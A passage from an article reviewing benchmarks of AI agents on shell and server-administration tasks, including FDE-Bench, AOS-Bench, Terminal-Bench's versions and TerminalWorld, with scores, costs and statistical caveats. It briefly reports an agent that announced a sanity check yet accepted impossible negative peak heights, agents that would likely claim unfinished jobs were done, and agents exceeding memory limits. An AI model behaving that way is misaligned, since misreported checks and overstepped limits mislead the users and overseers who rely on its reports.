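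OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 completed all eight tasks. A fourth model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, completed the four network tasks but only two of the four server tasks. Its command to read the firewall's settings had a syntax error, and its command for the system report was incomplete. It might have completed both tasks in a harness that allows more attempts.

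The network scan was easier than the search by Shlegeris's agent. Härer's prompt gave the range of addresses and named the scanning tool, and the agent did not have to log in to anything it found. The paper's example gives the range as 10.1.1.0/24 and the expected machine as 10.11.1.24, which is outside it. This is probably a misprint, because all four models passed the network tasks.

Eight tasks are too few to prove much. An agent that succeeds at 69% of similar tasks would still complete all eight about one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly a third. The results also leave some doubt that the small model was worse than R1. If two failures fell at random among the two models' 16 trials, both would land on the small model almost a quarter of the time. Härer wanted to show that his software for specifying and running agents was feasible, and the results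 do support that.

Differences between models are clearer on larger sets of tasks. *ShellBench* (November 2026) covers 100 everyday tasks and five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored between 62.5 and 74.7 across its four settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of the price per unit of text, and Claude Fable 5.2 were within three points of Astra in every setting. GPT-6 Luna, at a hundredth of Astra's price, scored only 18.8 to 38.4. So the choice of model still matters a great deal for everyday work, even though very small models can tie with large ones on BashBench's single commands.

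### Setting up and repairing services

Professional administrators spend much of their time making applications run reliably on servers. In September 2026, Ding, Zhan and colleagues tested agents on this work with the 136 tasks of *FDE-Bench*. The application's code is already finished, and the agent writes or repairs the configuration files that package it in a container, connect it to other services and monitor its health. Many of the tasks involve Kubernetes, a system that manages large numbers of containers and restarts those that fail.

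In one task, a customer needs an inventory service that reads from a catalogue database. The service must report "ready" at a web address only while the database is reachable, and it must provide a measurement that a monitoring program can collect. The agent can build and start everything in a sandbox to test it. After the agent submits its files, the harness shuts the whole system down, rebuilds it elsewhere from those files and runs hidden tests. An agent gets no credit if it gets the service running by hand without recording the fix in the files. This rule is sensible because such a fix is lost the next time somebody rebuilds the system.

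The hidden tests check whether the containers build, whether they start and stay up, whether the service behaves correctly, and whether it meets the remaining requirements, such as keeping passwords out of plain text. A task counts as solved only if all four checks pass. Each model had one trial per task, and all models used the same simple harness.

| Model | Tasks solved | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|
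| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 37.5 |

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate is 67% to 82%, and Ding and colleagues found no reliable difference between it and Claude Sonnet 5. Models differ far more in how many tool calls they make, mostly commands and file edits, than in their success rates. GPT-5.6 Terra solved nearly as many tasks as Sonnet 5 with less than a third of the tool calls.

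Of the 952 trials, 313 failed. The most common problem, in 110 of them, was a system that built correctly but did not start or stay up. For example, some of the applications warm up slowly, and a health check copied from a standard template times out before they are ready. Another 97 systems started but behaved wrongly, 54 broke one of the remaining requirements, and 52 failed to build. A third of the failed trials ended because the agent reached a limit on tool calls or time, so some of them might have succeeded with higher limits.

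Agents were much better at repairing configurations than at creating new ones. Averaged over the seven models, they solved 82.0% of the 70 repair tasks and 51.3% of the 66 new set-ups. Every model did better on repair, and the ten tasks that no model solved were all new set-ups. The two groups contain different tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty unrelated to repair. But a broken configuration is usually mostly right and gives the agent an error to trace, whereas a new set-up leaves many choices open.

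The repair results are encouraging for fault-finding, with some reservations. Ding and colleagues inserted faults, modelled on real incidents, into working configurations. No customers depended on these systems, so the agent could experiment freely. A fault in a live service is harder to handle, since a careless restart can make the outage worse. Two other benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, begin with services already running, and Ding and colleagues treat work on running services as a separate stage from configuration.

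Ding and colleagues also had to repair their own test. In a pilot version, the descriptions that agents could read revealed 58 of the 61 values that the hidden tests checked for. A script that copied these values into configuration files, without a language model, solved the pilot tasks. The researchers discarded those results, rewrote the descriptions and now reject any task that such a script can solve.

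The table leaves out the largest models, which would probably do better. In July, Claude Opus 5 solved 11 of 12 tasks in a separate trial, and it later solved earlier versions of four of the ten tasks that none of the other seven models had solved. Human direction may also help. A junior engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 through Claude Code solved 23 of 25 tasks, while the same model working alone in the simpler harness solved 18. Because there was only one participant and the harnesses differed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the engineer.

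### Several jobs on one machine

AOS-Bench (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) sends an agent a stream of tasks on one machine with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. Many of the tasks come from existing benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, and they include building software and processing data. They have little to do with user accounts or networks. The test is relevant to administration mainly because the agent has to decide what to run and when, as on a busy server that receives new work before the old work is finished.

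In the harder version, 20 tasks arrive over an hour and the agent has four hours in all. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, earned 75.5% of the available credit when it did each task separately and 62.5% when the tasks shared the machine. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the same harness, fell from 58.1% to 35.4%. All five combinations of model and harness lost at least 13 points.

Most of these losses occurred because agents left tasks untouched, ran out of time or used more memory than the machine was supposed to have, and had little to do with their ability at the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked through the tasks one at a time in every run and never started 48% of them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, exceeded the memory limit in 40% of its harder trials, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 20%. The containers did not enforce the limit, so Zhu and colleagues withheld credit for tasks completed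 after an agent exceeded it. On a real server, Linux might have killed programs to free memory.

Zhu and colleagues also tried different scheduling policies. A fixed rule of running two tasks at a time, regardless of which tasks they were, came within four points of the best results from agents that managed the queue themselves. Under every policy, typical processor use stayed below 30% while tasks were waiting.

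## Terminal-Bench and its successive versions

Terminal-Bench is the test of command-line work that AI companies report most often. Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computing research, released it in May 2025. Its maintainers have since replaced or revised the tasks five times. A score is hard to interpret without its version number, because in July 2026 the best agents solved over 80% of the tasks in one version and about a third of those in the next.

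### What a task contains

A task is a folder of ordinary files that contain its instruction, container definition, human-written solution and tests. *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task*, by the software company Quesma, describes a toy example (Harbor is the program that runs the trials). The file `instruction.md` holds the text the agent reads, a Dockerfile lists the steps for building the container, `solve.sh` is the solution and `test.sh` runs the tests. A settings file limits the agent to 15 minutes, one processor core and 4 GB of memory. Tasks in recent versions are much bigger. The median task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, according to Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*.

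The solution exists to test the task itself. Before the maintainers accept a task, they run the solution, which must pass every test, and a dummy agent that does nothing, which must fail. The first check catches tests that even the known answer fails, and the second catches tests that the untouched container already passes. Some faulty tasks still get through, for example when the tests check for something that isn't in the instruction but that whoever wrote the solution knew about.

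A working solution proves that the task is possible. It doesn't provide a human pass rate to compare with an agent's, because the person who wrote it knew the task well and could take as long as necessary.

### Fitting two peaks

Version 1.0 includes the experimental physics task in which an agent announced a sanity check and then accepted negative peak heights. The container holds a file with a Raman spectrum, and the agent has to fit two known peaks in it. When light hits a material, a little of it comes back with a changed wavelength. A Raman spectrum records how much light comes back at each size of change, and its peaks help to identify the material.

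Epoch AI reprints part of the instruction. It asks for four numbers for each peak: `x0`, `gamma`, `amplitude` and `offset`. They stand for the peak's position, its width, its height and the level of the background. The usual formula for a peak of this kind is:

```
y = offset + amplitude × gamma² / ((x − x0)² + gamma²)
```

A competent person would first look at the file and notice that its values are in nanometres. Physicists normally give the positions of these peaks in wavenumbers, the number of waves in a centimetre, so the person must divide 10,000,000 by each value. One of the two peaks is labelled "2D", the name of a peak of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) at a wavenumber of about 2,700. In the unconverted file it would appear near 3,700.

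The next step is to select the data around each peak and run a fitting routine, which adjusts the four numbers until the curve fits the data as closely as possible. The routine returns four numbers for almost any stretch of data, even one without a peak. The agent in Terminal-Bench's example looked for the peaks at the usual wavenumbers without first converting the file, so the routine fitted its curve to the wrong data. The negative amplitude in the agent's result describes a dip, which should have alerted it to the mistake.

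The agent then saves its numbers in the requested format and stops. A test only has to open the file and check that each number is close enough to the known value. The agent scores zero if it gets either peak wrong.

The agent in this example could open files, run programs and save results, so even in the first version, a failed trial did not necessarily mean that the agent was bad at using the shell.

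### Six versions in eighteen months

| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score at or near launch | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 43.2% (Claude Opus 4) | 52% (Warp, June 2025) |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 49.6% | 82% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 83.2% (GPT-5.5) | 87.6% (Claude Opus 5.5, by October 2026) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
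| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 53.9% (Claude Opus 5) | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| 4.1 | by November 2026 | 66 | 71.2% (Copilot Fusion) | |

The tasks in version 1.0 ranged from configuring networks to playing games. Anthropic measured 43.2% for Claude Opus 4, the lowest score in the report that accompanied the model. Merrill and Shaw (2025), two of the benchmark's creators, took this as evidence that their test was still useful. A month later Warp, which makes a terminal program, reached 52%. Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that only Warp's agent solved some of the tasks, including setting up a web server for the version-control system Git.

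Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, wrote that a new version was needed because agents were improving and some of the old tasks were unreliable. One task required the agent to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defences against automated programs, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes tasks and funding, version 2.0 also dropped a very easy "Hello World" task because it did not resemble paid work.

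Agents solved 20 to 30% of the 2.0 tasks while the maintainers were developing them. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached 82%, averaged over 445 trials, five per task, according to the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. In May the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 faulty tasks and left the other 61 unchanged (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking.

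Version 3.0 was a new test that kept the Terminal-Bench name. Its tasks extend to finance, accounting, engineering and mathematics (Shaw, 2026, *Terminal-Bench 3.0*), and agents may have to produce a music score, a design for a machine part or a formal proof. Version 4.0, released about a month later, removed eight of these tasks, repaired others, added none and gave agents eight hours for each task. Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and corrects the verifiers.

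Copilot Fusion, the leading entry on Terminal-Bench 4.1 in late November, may be a system of several models rather than a single one. GitHub, whose programming assistant is called Copilot, describes a system that coordinates several models in *Project HydraFusion*, so the two are probably related. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page that also covers newer versions, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 as the next two entries on 4.1, both with 65.8%.

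The version numbers have had a fixed meaning since 4.0. A change in the first digit means that the tasks, time limits or computing resources are different, so testers must run every agent again. When only the second digit changes, testers can keep the agents' output files and mark them again with the new verifiers. A change in the third digit does not affect scores. Under this rule, 2.1 would have been a new major version, because it changed some tasks' time and memory limits. The rule also means that 4.0 is not a harder sequel to 3.0, although its number could be read that way.

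### One model with scores of 83.8% and 33.8%

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In Claude Code it scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on 3.0. The tasks had changed, while the model and the harness had not. Other models fell even further:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
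| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

It helps to write the score as a formula. If an agent solves task 1 with probability p₁, task 2 with probability p₂ and so on, its expected score on N tasks is:

```
(p₁ + p₂ + … + pN) / N
```

An agent's score depends on which tasks the maintainers include as well as on its probability of solving each one. The maintainers want tasks that current agents often fail, because a test that every good agent passes cannot rank them. Terminal-Bench describes version 3.0 as the hardest and highest-quality benchmark the community could make in the open. The best score at launch, about a third, reflects this aim as much as the agents' ability.

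A user's own work contains a different mix of tasks from the benchmark. Suppose nine in ten of the jobs a user gives an agent are routine, and the agent succeeds at 99% of them. If the tenth job is as hard as a typical task in 3.0 and the agent succeeds at 34% of those, its overall success rate is 92.5%. Another user, who does the easy jobs personally and uses the agent only when stuck, might see it fail most of the time. To predict either result from the benchmark score, users would need to know how hard their jobs are compared with the benchmark's tasks.

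The harder versions separate strong models better. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. But version 2.1 may well be more relevant to work on an ordinary server. Tasks in version 3.0 include processing medical claims, writing out the notes of a choral recording and stopping a web page from shifting as it loads. An agent that fails all of these can still be excellent at finding a machine on a network.

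Another limitation is the small number of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on version 4.0, with a published margin of 3.1 points either way, but that margin covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks. With a different 66 tasks from a large pool of similar ones, the score could easily have been several points higher or lower, and a 95% margin that accounted for this could be as wide as 11 or 12 points either way. The choice of tasks matters less when comparing two models that attempted the same ones, because a lucky or unlucky selection tends to affect both.

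Scores on a fixed version are therefore a good measure of progress, and scores on 4.0 have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scored 23.6%. Opus 5 scored 53.9% in July, and Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% in September. Anthropic's Sonnet line rose from 12.4% to 61.8% between the end of June and the end of September. Most of these tasks have been public since July, which may have helped the newest models, but this is unlikely to explain gains of 40 or 50 points.

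### When a task becomes too easy

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench counted a task as saturated when every size of model in every family of the latest generation solved it five times out of five. The GPT-5.6 family, for example, comes in three sizes (Sol, Terra and Luna), and a task stays in the benchmark if even the smallest of them fails it once.

Only two of the 74 tasks met this standard. Six others were removed for different reasons: models refused to do two of them, solutions to another two had become public, and the maintainers could not resolve problems with the last two.

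The rule for removing tasks is so strict that many easy ones remain. If nine models each solve a task 95% of the time, the chance that all nine succeed in all five trials is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the task would most likely stay in the benchmark. Keeping such a task is reasonable, because even a small difference in reliability can matter to a user. But it means that a score on 4.0 still includes some tasks that the leading models almost always solve.

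Retiring a task lowers the scores of the agents that could do it. Fable 5's 33.8% on version 3.0 corresponds to 25 of the 74 tasks. If two tasks that it always solves were removed, it would have 23 of 72, or 31.9%, with the same ability. If the maintainers kept retiring tasks that agents can solve and adding harder ones, the leading score could stay near 50% for years while agents improved steadily.

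Maintainers usually leave a benchmark unchanged. The leading agents then all score close to the ceiling, and the remaining differences may reflect faulty tasks more than ability. On version 2.1, Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard had Grok 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra within one point of one another. Terminal-Bench's maintainers keep changing the test, which makes sense for comparing new models, provided that people who quote a score also give the version, as Shaw asks model developers to do.

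### Frontier, small and open-weight models

The gap between large and small models depends heavily on the version. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) covers 76 combinations of model and harness, nearly all in Terminus 2, which makes the models easier to compare. Vals AI is an independent testing company, which is useful because OpenAI, Anthropic and other model makers help pay for the official leaderboard runs. Vals AI and the official leaderboard both report 80.5% for Claude Fable 5 in Terminus 2.

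Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's list for version 2.1 as of 1 October 2026, solving 87.6% of the tasks at an average cost of 50 cents each. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its family, solved 79.0% for about 5 cents each. The gap was much wider on version 4.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% and Luna 17.3%. Small models can do most of the moderately difficult tasks in 2.1, but they fall far behind on long and specialised ones.

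Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show a similar pattern. Chinese companies make most of the strong ones. In Vals AI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 80.9% on version 2.1. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 76.4% at about 2 cents a task. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models available in the spring, got the same score in the same harness but cost 74 cents a task. The lowest-ranked model on the list, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, scored 10.9%, so some current models still fail most of the older tasks.

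Chinese models were well behind the leaders on version 4.0 until recently. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of them in the October results in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, with 41.8%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed most or all of the gap. It came first in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* in late November with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). Snorkel AI gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 60.9%, which would put it third behind Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Differences in harness and settings could easily account for the six points between its two scores, so it is safer to place Kimi K3.1 Pro in the leading group than to call it the winner.

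Cheaper models from the large American companies are catching up too, though unevenly. GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, solved 50.3% of the tasks in version 4.0, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Terra, at half the price per unit of text. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI still recommends larger models for the most complex programming work. GPT-6 Luna scored 16.4% on version 4.0, about the same as its predecessor's 17.3%, but its run cost about a third as much.

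### Cost, tokens and actions

A full run on version 4.0 consists of five trials for each of the 66 tasks, or 330 in all. Snorkel AI lists what such runs cost and how many tokens they used (a token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, often a short word or part of a longer one). Dividing the cost by the number of successful trials gives the price of one success, in the last column here:

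| Model | Score | Cost of run | Tokens, billions | Cost per solved trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | $4,700 | 8.0 | $22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | $7,300 | 19.4 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | $3,300 | 1.5 | $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | $600 | 1.5 | $3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | $6,200 | 2.7 | $32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8% | $2,700 | 8.7 | $20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | $100 | 3.9 | $2 |
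| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | $9,600 | 21.6 | $234 |

More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. Sonnet 5's run cost the most on the leaderboard but tied for the second-lowest score, while GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at less than a fifth of the cost. Smaller models do not always save money either, because they may need more tokens to do the same work. Anthropic charges less per token for Sonnet than for Opus, but Sonnet 5.5 used more than twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5 and cost more overall. In Vals AI's tests on version 2.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B cost 68 cents a task, more than Opus 5.5, and solved far fewer tasks.

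GPT-6 Luna costs only about $2 per success, but its successes are probably mostly on the easier tasks. A user could try Luna first and call a stronger model only when it fails. This works on a benchmark, where a verifier reports every failure, but on a home server the user would have to detect the failures.

Harder tasks also cost more to attempt. Official runs of GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort setting averaged about 95 cents per trial on version 2.1 and about $5 on version 4.0. Costs also varied widely within version 2.1, where a full run of 445 trials cost $134 with Grok 4.5 and $2,059 with GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI.

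Opus 5.5 used about 24 million tokens per trial, many times more than fits in a typical context window. The total is probably this large because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the model reads 200 tokens on the first turn, 400 on the second and 100,000 on the 500th. The total over 500 turns is about 25 million, although the conversation never exceeds 100,000. Companies charge much less for text that the model has recently read. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million tokens of new input, 5 cents per million tokens of repeated input and $5 per million tokens of output.

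Models with similar scores can also work quite differently. On version 3.0, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than a point apart, but Sol used about half as many tokens and cost about 40% less. Terminal-Bench's plot of individual trials shows that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote more text and took fewer actions than Sol and Terra. Sol and Terra do less of their reasoning before typing a command and rely more on seeing what happens.

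These habits are not fixed for each model. On FDE-Bench, which tests setting up and repairing services, GPT-5.6 Terra made far fewer tool calls than Claude Sonnet 5, the reverse of the pattern on Terminal-Bench. Both models ran in the same harness on FDE-Bench, whereas on Terminal-Bench the OpenAI models ran in Codex and the Anthropic models in Claude Code. It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the harness, because the tasks and the Claude model also differed.

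## Tests rebuilt from recorded terminal sessions

Contributors to Terminal-Bench decide what makes a good task. Terminal-Bench describes the 89 tasks in version 2.0 as "inspired by problems from real workflows", but a real problem can still be rare. Tests can also be built from records of what people typed. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) did this with public recordings of terminal sessions and published 1,530 tasks.

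### From 80,870 recordings to 200 checked tasks

The recordings come from asciinema, a website where programmers share terminal sessions as text that others can replay. A recording contains the commands and their output in order, usually with a title. It includes neither a verifier nor the environment in which the commands ran. Chu and colleagues used language models to supply both.

Filtering reduced the 80,870 recordings to 9,492. About 37% were either trivial (fewer than three commands, for example) or contained passwords or other sensitive material. Another 27% involved full-screen programs such as text editors, so the finished test doesn't include programs like the editor that Terminus couldn't handle when it had to build the Linux kernel. A language model rejected a further 8% as aimless.

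A language model then inferred from each transcript what result the person had wanted, wrote an instruction asking for it, and extracted a reference solution from the commands. Next, an agent tried to rebuild the original computer as a container and succeeded for 5,035 sessions. In over 90% of the failures, the agent used up its budget or the harness crashed, so many of the discarded sessions were probably usable.

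The last step was to write a verifier and test it. In one of the examples on the project's website, TerminalWorld (2026), the agent has to install an SSH server that listens on port 3000 instead of 22. It must also disable SELinux, a Linux security system that restricts what programs may do. A solution could look like this:

```
sudo dnf install -y openssh-server
sudo sed -i 's/^#*Port .*/Port 3000/' /etc/ssh/sshd_config
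sudo sed -i 's/^SELINUX=.*/SELINUX=disabled/' /etc/selinux/config
```

Chu and colleagues put every verifier through three test runs. AllPassing runs the full solution and Nop (short for "no operation") runs an agent that does nothing, as in Terminal-Bench's checks. Partial evidently runs an incomplete solution, such as the first line above, which the verifier must reject. This catches a verifier that only checks for an installed SSH server and ignores the port. The 1,530 tasks are those that passed all three runs.

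Four of the researchers then picked 200 of the longer and more specialised tasks to check by hand. They entered each container, ran the solution step by step, fixed what was broken and confirmed that the instruction stated everything the tests required. All the published scores are for these 200 tasks, called TerminalWorld-Verified. Their solutions average 14.8 commands, compared with 12.0 across all 1,530 tasks, so agents would probably score somewhat higher on the full set.

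### Results for eight models

Each model attempted each task once in the Terminus 2 harness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks, 62.5%, and MiniMax M2.7 the fewest, 49.0%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, came second and third with 57.5% and 57.0%. Their runs cost about $18 each, compared with $63 for Opus 4.7 and $100 for GPT-5.5. In 5 to 11 of each model's 200 trials, the harness failed before the agent started. These trials count as failures, and leaving them out raises the scores by 1.5 to 3.1 points.

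The results are from the spring of 2026, and the paper's November revision still covers only these eight models. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) uses the same 200 tasks to test agents trained for research, but with limits of 64 turns and ten minutes that Chu and colleagues did not impose. Newer models would very probably beat 62.5%, given how quickly scores on fixed versions of Terminal-Bench have risen.

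Pass rates varied widely with the type of work. Averaged over the eight models, they were 87.5% for setting up software environments and 78.1% for building and testing software, but only 39.3% for debugging, 39.1% for scripting and automation, and 28.1% for performance optimisation. The optimisation figure equals 9 passes in 32 trials or 18 in 64, so it must come from only four or eight tasks. The scripting figure is more reliable because it matches 100 passes in 256 trials on 32 tasks.

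Tasks whose solutions need more than 20 commands were consistently hard, with pass rates between 25% and 41%, while some groups of tasks with 6 to 10 commands reached 71%. But length does not explain why pass rates were higher for building software than for scripting, because the building tasks have longer solutions. A more important reason may be that a failed build prints an error, whereas a script that produces slightly wrong output often prints nothing unusual.

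With Terminus 2, failed trials used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones on average. For GPT-5.5 the ratio was 14. Chu and colleagues argue that agents without a good plan or stopping rule keep exploring and use more tokens without getting closer to a solution. This suggests a user could treat an unusually long session as a warning, but the pattern is much weaker with other agents. In Claude Code, failed trials with Opus 4.7 used only 1.4 times as many tokens as successful ones, and in Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 used slightly fewer tokens when it failed.

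### Near misses and unused tools

In 66.4% of the failed trials, the agent followed a reasonable plan but got an important detail of the result wrong. One of these trials involved `make`, which builds software by following named recipes in a file called Makefile. The agent should have run the recipe `build-v5` with `make build-v5`, but it typed `make -f Makefile-v5`, which uses a different file of recipes.

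Another agent had to write rules that control which containers in a Kubernetes system may communicate. The instruction specified the syntax of Calico, a networking add-on, which selects containers with expressions like `app == 'web'`. The agent instead used Kubernetes' own syntax, which writes the same selection as `matchLabels: {app: web}`. Both agents would probably have told their user the job was done.

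Chu and colleagues put more weight on a different finding. In 55.3% of the failed trials, the agent never ran a specialised tool that the reference solution used. In one task the agent had to produce a DjVu file, a format for scanned documents. The container already had two programs for this, `cjb2` and `djvumake`. With a black-and-white image as input, one line would normally be enough:

```
cjb2 page.pbm page.djvu
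```

The agent spent 56 turns building the file's binary contents by hand and never tried either program. A person who did not know the format could have found `djvumake` at once by searching the installed programs for "djvu".

The 55.3% is hard to interpret without the same figure for successful trials, which may also be high. Agents often succeed using different commands from the person in the recording. Chu and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of distinct commands that the agent and the reference solution share by the number that appear in either. The median among successful trials was 21.4%. An agent would get that score if it used nine distinct commands, the reference used eight, and they shared three (3/14).

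For example, in one task the agent had to extract a password from a recording of network traffic. The reference solution used the program `ettercap`, but agents passed with `tshark` and a few lines of Python. Skipping a specialised tool is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The DjVu agent's mistake was to keep going for 56 turns without checking what else was available.

### A correlation from eight models

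Chu and colleagues compared models' scores on their test with the same models' official Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. The correlation was only 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line. They concluded that success on tasks written by experts transfers only weakly to real work.

The size of the sample is a serious problem for this conclusion. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r between the scores of n models comes from a standard transformation:

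```
z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.20 / 0.80) ≈ 0.20
standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √5 ≈ 0.45
interval for z: 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.45, or about −0.67 to 1.08
converted back to r: about −0.59 to 0.79
```

With eight models, the result is compatible with either a strong positive or a fairly strong negative relationship between the two tests.

The official scores also come from different harnesses and settings. GPT-5.5 got 82.7% on Terminal-Bench in Codex CLI at a very high effort setting, but it took TerminalWorld in Terminus 2 at medium effort. If GPT-5.5 is left out, the correlation among the other seven models is 0.57. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* offers a fairer comparison, because it lists all eight models in Terminus 2:

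| Model | TerminalWorld-Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0, official | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.5% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 57.5% | 66.7% | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 57.0% | 63.5% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 54.0% | 65.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.5% | 82.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.0% | 67.9% | 56.2% |
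| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 47.2% |

Vals AI lists the DeepSeek model only as "V4", but it is probably the same one. With these scores the correlation rises to 0.46, and the interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. The table also weakens the claim that TerminalWorld is the harder test. Every model scores lower on TerminalWorld than on Terminal-Bench in the official figures, but four of the eight score slightly higher on it in Vals AI's.

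Two other features of the data probably lower the correlation. First, each model had one trial on each of 200 tasks, which gives its score a margin of error of about seven points either way. Five of the eight models are within four points of one another on TerminalWorld, so chance could easily reorder them. Second, all eight models are strong. Vals AI's list includes some that pass only 2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and adding a few of those would almost certainly raise the correlation, because a model that can barely use a shell will fail both tests.

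GPT-5.5 led Vals AI's list but came sixth of eight on TerminalWorld, though it ran in Terminus 2 both times. The lower effort setting may explain some of the difference, and TerminalWorld may also require knowledge that Terminal-Bench does not. About 91% of the 1,280 different commands in TerminalWorld's solutions do not appear in Terminal-Bench.

### What recordings leave out

People usually publish recordings to show something, and Chu and colleagues describe the sessions as planned demonstrations. Some contain more than 20 commands in less than a minute, too fast for anyone working out a problem. The filter that removed aimless sessions may also have removed some real debugging, in which people try things that do not work. Only 36 of the 1,530 tasks are about debugging and only 34 are about networks, so the test has little bearing on a request like finding a computer on a network and logging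 in to it.

Recordings also preserve people's shortcuts. A careful administrator who moved an SSH server to port 3000 would normally leave SELinux on and add an exception for that port. The person in the recording presumably turned SELinux off, so an agent has to do the same to pass. An expert writing the task from scratch might have asked for the exception, which would test skill better but reflect what people do less accurately.

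Rebuilding removes other parts of the original situation. Chu and colleagues disconnected the containers from the network during trials so that agents could not look up solutions. Yet one hand-checked task requires the agent to download James Joyce's *Ulysses* from a website, and another requires it to back up a folder to Google's cloud storage. Such tasks are possible only if the container holds a substitute for the outside service, so the agent does not have to deal with an expired login or a slow connection.

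Because language models wrote the instructions, solutions and verifiers, a task can also misrepresent what the person in the recording was trying to do. Three of the researchers checked a random 150 of the 1,530 tasks. To avoid being influenced by the finished task, each read the recording first and wrote down what the person seemed to want. By majority vote, they judged 136 tasks (90.7%) faithful to that goal. In the other 14, the model had kept only a minor step, mistaken a side effect for the goal, or replaced the real work with a simulation. Given the sample size, between 90 and 230 of the 1,530 tasks probably have such a fault. The researchers were judging their own test, although they agreed with one another on more than nine tasks in ten.

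Tasks written by experts have faults too, as the 28 repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed. Experts can aim for a chosen difficulty and explain what a task is meant to measure, but they write slowly and favour problems that interest them. The TerminalWorld pipeline can run again whenever people upload new recordings, though about 10% of its current tasks run on old systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, whose normal sources of software updates have closed.

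### Requests from one organisation's employees

Sessions in which people give work to an agent are closer to what agents face in practice than demonstrations by people working alone. In June 2026, Lv, Li and colleagues published *REALCLAWBENCH*, a test built from such sessions. The users were employees of an organisation that ran its own installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and run commands.

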